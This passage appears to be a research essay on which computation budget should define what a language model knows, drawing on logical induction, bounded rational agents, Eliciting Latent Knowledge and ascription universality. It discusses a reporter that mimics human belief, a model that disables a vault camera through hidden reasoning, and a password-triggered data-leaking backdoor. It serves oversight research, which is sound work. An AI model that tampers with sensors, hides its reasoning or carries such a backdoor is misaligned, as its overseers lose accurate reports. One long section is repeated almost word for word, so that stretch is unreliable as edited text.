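A day is not much like a token either. Each day, a logical inductor reprices every statement, may use more computing time than the day before, and receives new proven theorems from outside. A thinking token takes one forward pass of nearly fixed size and usually concerns a single question, and no outside process confirms its steps unless the model has a tool. A round of training is more like a day in some respects, because it can change the model's answers to every question, and in reinforcement learning a checker supplies verified results, much as the deductive process does.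 However, training doesn't give the model more layers for its next answer.

The guarantees of logical induction are harder to apply to language models than its notation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices on finitely many days are changed arbitrarily, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0. So any finite record of a language model's answers, however incoherent, could be the first days of a logical inductor, and no experiment could show whether the model satisfies the criterion.

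The theory also doesn't predict how long a theorem's price will take to converge. No computable function can take any theorem and return a day after which its price is sure to stay above 0.99, because such a function could be used to decide mechanically whether any given statement has a proof. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this kind of gap as a target for further research, since the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task or set an upper limit on what it can do. A definition of model knowledge that includes a computation budget needs such an estimate.

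Ordinary training doesn't impose the logical induction criterion, because neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning includes a penalty for probabilities that a betting program could profit from. A more accurate model would presumably leave fewer such opportunities, though.

Researchers can still test finite versions of the idea by checking whether a simple betting rule makes money from a model's probabilities on a fixed set of questions. The consistency tests from earlier sections do this at a single budget. For example, Davidson and colleagues' models confirmed both the old and the new version of an invented fact. If a model gave each version a probability of 0.9, a trader could sell it one share of each for a total of $1.80 and owe at most $1, since the two versions can't both be true.

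One could test a model across reasoning budgets by checking whether an outsider can predict how its probabilities will change. Suppose a model immediately assigns each of 100 numbers a 0.7 probability of being prime, and after thinking, its average probability is 0.3. Suppose also that each number has a share that pays $1 if the number is prime. A trader who sold the 100 shares at the first price and bought them back at the second would make $40 without checking whether any of the numbers was prime. This would show that the quick and considered probabilities are inconsistent, but not which were closer to the truth.

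A large change on one question does not by itself give a trader a way to profit. To gain from the drop from 0.89 to 0 for 8,051, a seller would have to pick out that number in advance. Someone who sold a share at 89 cents for every number between 7,500 and 8,500 that survived 22 divisions would lose about $12 on the primes and gain less than $3 on the three composites. A buyer of those shares would make a profit, which shows again that the heuristic is too cautious.

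### Choosing under a limited budget

Another drawback Garrabrant and colleagues list is that their algorithm makes no decisions, even about what to think about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to choices. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and then choose, which is probably impossible in practice. If the agent can't predict the digit any better than a coin toss, taking the 0.6 seems rational.

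Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and states a reward for it, called its promise. Two conditions make the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
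- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the running total of reward minus promise in those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a guaranteed reward x, which varies by round, and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. Its promise always holds, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. In tests it earns ½ on average, more than it promised, so the agent's estimate must also approach at least ½. Because estimates can't exceed rewards on average, the agent must earn at least the larger of x and ½. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only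 by almost always taking x when x is above ½ and the digit when x is below ½.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets small allowances so it can bid again, and these shrink fast enough that the agent's average overestimate goes to zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates. Except in trivial cases, no agent that runs within a given time limit can meet the standard for all hypotheses that run within the same limit.

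The theory does not determine the right choice in any single decision. An agent that meets both conditions may bet badly on the digits of π at first, as long as it learns. Oesterheld and colleagues go further and state that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, or the right odds today on an unsolved conjecture. The case of 8,051 suggests why, since the best program for factoring it just prints 83 × 97, and every question has a similar program with the answer built in.

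Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their approach with bounded optimality, an older one by Stuart Russell and others. A program is boundedly optimal if it does best among all the programs that meet a given limit, which leaves the hard choice to the designer instead of the agent. Developing a language model looks more like bounded optimality, since the developers fix the number of layers and then search for weights that do well on many questions. Boundedly optimal programs are generally hard to find, and training isn't guaranteed to find one. The auction's guarantee holds only in the long run.

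An agent also can't simply take a logical inductor's probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected reward, because that would require sensible probabilities for what would happen if it chose differently, which logical inductors don't reliably provide. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion would also make an agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

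## Which budget a definition of model knowledge should fix

Anyone who trains a system to report what a model knows has to limit how much computation counts toward that knowledge, because with no limit the model would know every theorem. In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues set this limit mostly by how they arranged the computation.

### What the 2021 set-up allows

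"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts with a model that does some ordinary task, such as predicting what the camera in a vault will show. A solution to the problem it poses is a modified model that does the task about as well, runs in about the same time and takes a similar amount of computation to train. After producing all its other outputs, the modified model must also answer a question in plain language, and it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

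The order and the time limit together set a computation budget. Because the question comes last, the reporter can use everything the predictor computed while working out what was going on. It can't add much reasoning of its own, since the total time can increase only slightly. So knowledge here means roughly what one run of the model on this input produced.

Christiano and colleagues list conditions that together make a clear case that a model knew better, without formally defining knowledge. Let Z be the fact in question, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. Some feature of the computation must reliably track Z, and the model must do better at its task because of that feature. On this particular input, the model's output must also score much better than it would have if the truth about Z had been different. A predictor meets these conditions if it predicts a still picture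 of the diamond because it has worked out that a robber will disconnect the camera. A predictor whose forward pass represents the number 8,051 but not its factors has no feature that tracks the factor 97, no matter how easily it could find that factor.

An appendix makes this more concrete with a variational autoencoder made of three networks. One guesses a hidden variable z from the video so far and the planned actions. Another infers z from those plus the video that follows. The last predicts the later video from z:

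p(z | before, action), p(z | before, action, after), p(after | z)

In training, the reporter reads a single z drawn from the learned posterior and learns to answer questions about it in ways a person would judge correct. The posterior network outputs its distribution directly, without optimizing separately for each video, so z comes from one amortized inference. The reporter can't use information that z lacks because of the amortization gap, so by this standard the model doesn't know that information.

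One inference can take more than one forward pass, though. Christiano and colleagues generate z piece by piece, each depending on the ones before, much like a series of continuous thoughts. The designer chooses the length of z, and a z of 1,000 numbers could take 1,000 sequential steps. When the system is choosing actions, the later video doesn't exist yet, so z has to come from the first network and reflects less information than the z that the reporter received in training.

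Christiano and colleagues also consider predictors that reason at length. Such a predictor might use a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or a calculating device, to work towards a better forecast. Knowledge could then arise both in the part that decides what to write and in the algorithm that the writing carries out. A chain of thought fits this description well. They treat these two sources of knowledge as smaller versions of the original problem and put both off until someone solves the basic one. Their budget therefore covers a long chain of thought in principle, but most of their proposed methods are for a predictor without one.

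The reporter needs a budget too. Two different reporters could give the same answers in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it would call the diamond safe whenever the camera shows it. Because simulating a person takes computation, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters for computing time. But the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the problem, describes hard cases, including a huge predictor in which a single human concept depends on a constant fraction of all the variables. Translating then takes longer than simulating a person, so a tight time limit favors the human simulator.

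The call for solutions also limits what counts as human understanding. People may investigate with AI assistants, but only with those that a fixed amount of computation can train. With more time or help, they would understand facts that they now miss. The model, the reporter and the human therefore all have budgets, and the problem arises because training can give the model more understanding within its budget than people can reach within theirs.

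Christiano later remarked that it is harder to settle what a weaker model really knows, which is a reason to build examples from very capable models. The 2021 report also relies on clear cases. Every method proposed by then had failed on an example where nobody seriously doubted that the model knew better, so Christiano and colleagues saw no need for a formal definition yet. This is a reasonable way to reject bad methods, but it gives less guidance when a model could have worked something out and didn't, which is where the budget matters most.

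### Six candidate budgets

The limit closest to the 2021 report is **the computation actually run** on the input, however much that was. The best argument for it is causal. If a plan succeeds only because the camera fails, whatever made the model choose that plan is in the computation it ran, since computation it never ran can't have influenced the choice. The main objection is that this standard favors models that stop early. Suppose a model would notice within 200 more tokens that its plan cuts the camera's power, but it stops before then. By this standard it didn't know, so a developer who wanted fewer awkward reports could train it to write shorter chains of thought.

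A budget of one forward pass takes less compute to measure than extended reasoning, and it separates what training put into the weights from what the model derives afterward. It also rules out a chain of thought written to please a reader. Researchers often measure knowledge this way. Calderon and colleagues did so to test which facts a model encodes, but they didn't claim that a model knows nothing more. One forward pass is also a natural way to define knowledge, though no named researcher defends that definition. Its main problem is that what counts as knowledge would depend on the design of the network. A model that loops internally can run hundreds of layers in what one might call a single pass, while an ordinary model might need to write a few dozen words to recall a fact it has stored.

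The thinking setting used in deployment is also just one natural option. It describes the system people use. If a medical service runs a model with at most 2,000 thinking tokens, what the model could have done with 20,000 doesn't help the patient. But a company can change this setting without changing the weights, and it may offer the same model at several settings at once, so under this definition the model could know a fact for one customer and not for another.

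The limit could instead depend on the decision that someone is overseeing. On this view, the model knows whatever it can work out by its own methods within **the budget for the decision**, including tokens, samples, tools and the time left before it has to act. Soysal's account points in this direction, since it counts what an agent can easily and correctly compute and so can act on, but it doesn't tie the limit to a particular decision. The argument for doing so is that a fact can change what the model does only if the model can reach it in time. The objection is that nobody may be able to say what the budget is, since an agent that works for days, saves notes and starts copies of itself has no obvious limit.

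## Which budget a definition of model knowledge should fix

Anyone who trains a system to report what a model knows has to limit the computation that counts, because without a limit the model would count as knowing every theorem. Christiano and colleagues set one in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, mostly by how they arranged the computation.

### What the 2021 set-up allows

The problem starts with a model that does some ordinary task, such as predicting what the camera in a vault will show. A solution is a modified model that does the task about as well, runs in about the same time and takes a similar amount of computation to train. After producing all its other outputs, the modified model must also answer a question in plain language, without giving an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

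The order and the time limit together set a budget. The reporter can use everything the predictor computed while working out what was going on, because the question comes last, but it can't add much reasoning of its own, because the total time can increase only slightly. So knowledge here means roughly what one run of the model on this input produced.

Christiano and colleagues list conditions that together make a clear case that a model knew better, though they don't formally define knowledge. Let Z be a fact, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. Some feature of the computation must reliably track Z, and the model must do better at its task because of that feature. On this particular input, the model's output must also score much better than it would have if the truth about Z had been different. A predictor meets these conditions if it predicts a still picture of the diamond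 because it has worked out that a robber will disconnect the camera. A predictor whose forward pass represents the number 8,051 but not its factors has no feature that tracks the factor 97, even if it could easily find it.

An appendix makes this more concrete with a variational autoencoder made of three networks. One guesses a hidden variable z from the video so far and the planned actions. Another infers z from those plus the video that follows. The last predicts the later video from z:

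p(z | before, action), p(z | before, action, after), p(after | z)

In training, the reporter reads a single z drawn from the learned posterior, the middle distribution, and learns to answer questions about it in ways a person would judge correct. The posterior network outputs its distribution directly, without a separate optimization for each video, so z comes from one amortized inference. The reporter has no access to information that the amortization gap keeps out of z, so by this standard the model doesn't know it.

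But one inference can take more than one forward pass. Christiano and colleagues generate z piece by piece, each depending on the ones before, so a z of 1,000 numbers could take 1,000 sequential steps, much like a series of continuous thoughts. The designer chooses the length of z. When the system is choosing actions, the later video doesn't exist yet, so z has to come from the first network and reflects less information than the z the reporter was trained on.

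Christiano and colleagues also consider a predictor that improves its forecasts by reasoning at length in a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or a calculating device. Knowledge could then arise both in the part that decides what to write and in the algorithm that the writing carries out. A chain of thought fits this description well. They treat these two cases as smaller versions of the original problem and put both off until someone solves the basic one. Their budget therefore covers a long chain in principle, if the model wrote one, but most of their proposed methods are for a predictor without one.

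Setting **no limit** on the budget has the best-known defenders, though they had a different purpose. Halpern and colleagues' implicit knowledge and Stalnaker's picture of belief both correspond to this option, but they describe the information in a state, not what an agent can do with it. A definition with no limit doesn't depend on processing speed or network design, and it bounds what any amount of thinking could bring out of a model working alone. It fails as an account of what a model could honestly report because it makes every model logically omniscient.

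The remaining option is **no fixed budget**. We would report the probability P_b(φ) that a model gives φ at each budget b, instead of whether it knows φ. The closest precedents are Elga and Rayo's access tables in philosophy and the prices a logical inductor assigns each day in mathematics. This option discards the least information, because anyone who later settles on a feasible budget can look up the result for it. But training has to either reward or penalize a reporter that answers "unknown", and deciding which requires choosing a budget. The budget also needs more than one axis, since a thousand short samples and one long chain may use the same number of tokens and give different answers.

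### Matching every reasonable ascription

Christiano also proposes a way to avoid deciding what a computation really believes. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he requires an overseer to do at least as well as every set of beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the computation. He calls an overseer that can do this "ascription universal".

Let C be the computation and A the overseer, a system that answers questions. To find A's beliefs, we ask it. Christiano admits that this would fail for someone who is dishonest or who speaks only Spanish. For C, he allows several procedures:

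- We can treat C's answers, in some encoding, as its beliefs, or infer the beliefs that would explain those answers.
- We can treat C as pursuing a goal and infer what it must believe. If C picks chess moves, we might conclude that it expects a certain line of play to favor black.
- We can ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, then C "knows" that it is prime.
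- We can look at C under one condition only, or at one part of it. A bilingual system that answers differently in Spanish and English can get two sets of beliefs.

The procedure that ascribes knowledge to C must not do the "hard work" itself. Showing by trial division that 113,327 is prime takes 67 divisions. If C did them, or learned a reliable shortcut, then saying that C knows the number is prime only describes what C achieved. If C is a sheet of paper with the number written on it, we would have to do the divisions ourselves, so the knowledge would be ours. This rule excludes logical omniscience without fixing a number of steps. Christiano accepts that the rule is informal, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, if C simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in it, he assumes that C has beliefs about them, but finding them among the atoms might itself be hard work.

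Christiano then has to say what it means for the overseer to do at least as well. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's beliefs and 𝔼² the beliefs ascribed to C, each of which gives an expected value for any quantity X. We can't require 𝔼¹ to be closer to the truth on every quantity, because better-informed people are sometimes further off. Someone who learns that 8,051 is odd should double her probability that it is prime, although it isn't. Christiano therefore judges both sets of beliefs from a third point of view, 𝔼, which could be ours. The overseer's beliefs dominate if, for every bounded X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

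𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Suppose we learn that the overseer gives a plan a 2% chance of disabling the camera, while the beliefs ascribed to C give it 90%. If the overseer dominates, we should still expect 2% to be about right. If learning this makes us think the true chance is higher than 2%, then C has picked up something the overseer missed.

No single overseer can meet this standard for every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's resources grow with the computation C and writes the overseer as A[C]. He is mainly interested in overseers that are only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine with a modest slowdown.

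This turns the choice of a budget into a choice of C. If C is one forward pass, the overseer has to match what that pass worked out, using slightly more computation than the pass did. If C is a chain of 50,000 thinking tokens, the overseer has to match the conclusions of the whole chain and may use correspondingly more computation. It never has to supply an answer that C didn't compute. The proposal resembles the standard of the computation actually run in this respect, but its requirement applies to every computation and every reasonable way of reading it.

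The definition depends on 𝔼, so an AI company's engineers might find that their overseer dominates a model, while a chemist who knows something the overseer doesn't could disagree. Christiano considers this a defect that a better definition would probably remove. Nobody has shown how to build such an overseer. Christiano's practical suggestions include a debate between AI systems that are trained jointly with C and judged by a human, but he thinks none of his suggestions is plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

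### Four test cases

The candidates disagree most clearly on particular examples. In the ones below, the model normally runs with up to 50,000 thinking tokens per question.

#### A week of factoring

Pollard's rho needs roughly 32,000 rounds to factor an 18-digit number that is the product of two primes near a billion. If a model needs 1,000 tokens to write out each round and produces 50 tokens a second, the job takes 640,000 seconds, or a little over a week.

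It would be odd to say that the model knows the factors today, when an honest model could answer that it doesn't know them but could work them out in about a week. If the decision sets the budget, the verdict depends on the deadline. Suppose the larger factor is the code for a lock and the model has a month. The code then counts as known. That is the right warning for the person who guards the lock, but "the model can get the code" gives the same warning without calling it knowledge. The curve for this number shows the same fact more exactly, since it stays near zero until it rises at around 32 million tokens.

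The one-week estimate also assumes that the model works through the 32,000 rounds in its own reasoning. If it can run code, a short program does them in under a second. Measuring the budget only in thinking tokens would then make the model seem to need far longer to get the answer than it does.

#### A plan from a long chain

Suppose a reasoning model operates the vault. In a 20,000-token chain of thought, it works out that running the ventilation at full power will overload the camera's circuit and freeze the picture. It then issues the commands, and the software deletes the chain of thought. Afterward, someone asks whether the camera shows what is in the vault.

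Judged by the computation it actually ran, the model knew that it didn't. But if a fresh copy of the model sees only the list of commands and has to answer at once, it may say yes, and nothing in that pass has to contradict its answer. The model also issued the first command in a single pass, but that pass had the whole chain in its input. Under a one-pass budget, whether the model counts as knowing therefore depends on the text in the input, so a definition has to specify the input as well as the computation.

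The deployment setting is only a slightly better choice. The model might find the ventilation problem again in a new chain, but chains vary. If one in ten chains identifies the problem, ten chains will include at least one that does about 65% of the time. The original chain explains the action whether or not anyone can reproduce it, which is a strong reason to count the computation the model actually ran.

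That standard does not cover tampering that no model has reasoned about. Suppose a program generates 1,000 random sequences of commands, tries each in a physical simulator and keeps the one with the best final picture. If 0.2% of the sequences freeze the camera by accident, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 1,000 does, and a frozen picture of a safe diamond will score well. The program scores only the picture, so it would have kept the sequence just as readily if the diamond had really been safe. Nothing in the computation represents the tampering, so there is no knowledge of it to elicit. For such cases, Christiano suggests applying universality to the whole process, including the selection. An overseer who understood the whole process would at least know that the sequence had beaten 999 others on its picture alone, which is a good reason to inspect the camera.

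#### An input that nobody can find

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, scrambles any input into 256 bits. Suppose someone picks a random 256-bit number, publishes its hash, and asks for the smallest number with that hash. A large model has almost certainly seen the rules of SHA-256 in training, so its weights and the prompt determine the answer, just as 8,051 determines its smallest prime factor, 83. But the best known way to find the answer is essentially to try inputs, and there are about 10⁷⁷ of them. A machine that tried a billion billion a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

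Only the candidate with no limit implies that the model knows this number, and it would require an honest model to report something no physical process could compute. In Christiano's terms, anyone who ascribed the number to the model would have to do all the hard work. A curve handles this case without a special rule because it stays flat at every feasible budget.

In a variation more relevant to oversight, someone trains a model to leak data whenever its input contains a password, and the weights store only the password's hash. The model would recognize the password but could not produce it, so nobody should penalize its reporter for failing to name it. But the model checks every input for the password, so a reporter that reads the computation could in principle report that some password changes the model's behavior, which is what an overseer needs to know.

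#### A quick answer against a considered one

Suppose the model immediately says that 8,051 is prime, but after 500 tokens says that it is 83 × 97. The one-pass budget favors the first answer. The deployment setting and the budget for the decision favor the later one, as does the standard based on the computation actually run, since the chain is part of that computation once it exists. Christiano would not have to choose, because the two answers come from two conditions, like the bilingual system's Spanish and English, and an overseer has to do at least as well as both.

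A model's quick answer may not be its sincere one, even though the model has had no time to adjust it to its audience. In the hard cases listed by the Alignment Research Center, a model may be able to predict what a person will mistakenly believe about a question before it knows the true answer. Someone who glanced at 8,051, for example, would wrongly guess that it is prime. If training rewards answers that people approve of, cutting the model off early may produce the human simulator's answer, even if the model would reach the true one with a few hundred more tokens.

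The considered answer isn't always better. Models sometimes reason their way out of a correct answer, and a model can also use a long chain of reasoning to justify a conclusion it reached for other reasons. A sensible way to choose between the quick and considered answers is to check which has been right more often when they disagreed on similar questions. If they disagreed on 100 past yes-or-no questions of the same kind, and the considered answer was right on 80, then an honest model should give the considered answer with about 80% confidence. On questions full of irrelevant details, where Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell with longer reasoning, the quick answer might have been right more often.

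What the model should say also depends on the question. Suppose it approved a plan in one pass because it took the camera to be working, then concluded after more reasoning that the plan had disabled the camera. If someone asks whether the diamond is safe, the model should use its considered answer. But if someone asks why it approved the plan, it should say that it took the camera to be working, because that belief guided the action. If it gave its later conclusion as the reason, it would misreport its own history, even if everything it said about the vault was true.

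The table collects the verdicts.

| Budget | 18-digit number | Tampering plan | Input to the hash | 8,051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation actually run | Known only if the model did the work | Known | Not known | Composite, once the chain exists |
| One forward pass | Not known | Known only with the chain in view | Not known | Prime |
| Deployment setting | Not known without tools | Known if a new chain finds it | Not known | Composite |
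| Budget for the decision | Known if there is time | Known | Not known | Composite |
| No limit | Known | Known | Known | Composite |
| No fixed budget | Known from about 32 million tokens | Varies with the budget and the text in view | Not known at any feasible budget | Prime at 0 tokens, composite at 500 |

### What each choice costs in practice

A probe needs the least storage under the one-pass budget, because it reads the hidden states of only one pass. Counting the computation actually run means keeping every state along the chain, as does probing a model at its deployment setting. With 60 layers, 4,096 values per hidden state and two bytes per value, one token takes about half a megabyte, so the 20,000-token plan takes about 10 gigabytes.

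Finding the right state is a separate problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals, gives the example of a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. A claim's position in the list may depend on which other claims the predictor added first, so a reporter that always reads the same few positions could miss it. A chain of thought is similar, since a conclusion appears at whatever token the model reaches it. Letting the reporter choose where to look doesn't solve the problem, because working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer of the predictor's internal values than working out what is true.

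A probe also can't read a result that the model hasn't computed. To apply the budget for the decision, someone would have to let the model run for as long as it could and then probe it. With an unlimited budget, the training labels cause a problem. If they state that the factors of every number are known, training penalizes the probe for reporting "unknown" when the hidden states contain only the number. This pushes the probe to learn factoring or to guess, and its answers no longer describe the model. A large probe or a slow reporter raises the same doubt under any definition, because it may be computing the answer itself.

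A standard based on the computation actually run requires people who question a model directly to ask while the chain of thought is still in the input, and to allow little or no further thinking. If the model thinks again, its answer mixes what it knew with what it has just worked out. Asking without the chain or any thinking takes little compute, but it misses many of the facts a model has encoded, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests. Matching the budget for the decision can be very expensive. For the 18-digit number, a single answer would take 32 million tokens, or $320 at $10 per million.

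Measuring the curve by asking a question once with each of 0, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 thinking tokens takes 55,500 tokens in total, only 11% more than the largest setting alone. Extending the curve upward takes far more, since a single run with 500,000 tokens would use nine times as many tokens as all the others together. Every point also needs repeated samples. A model that must stop at 500 tokens may do worse than one that chose to stop there, so the low end of the curve can understate what the model could do with a short chain.

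Testing a model at one effort setting measures its performance only at that setting. If people will use that setting, and knowledge is defined as what the model knows there, the result is correct until someone changes the setting. It is weak evidence about other settings, because it doesn't show whether more effort would change the result. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested solved about twice as many competition problems with a large budget as with a small one, while higher effort made no meaningful difference to GPT-5.4's recall of basketball scores.

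The right budget depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the model would do more harm. A claim that a model can reliably do something useful should hold at the budget its users will get, while a claim that it can't do something dangerous should hold at the largest budget someone trying to misuse it could have, including tools and many attempts. If a harmful answer turns up in 2% of samples, an evaluator who draws one sample will probably report that the model doesn't know it, but someone who draws 50 has a 64% chance of getting it at least once.
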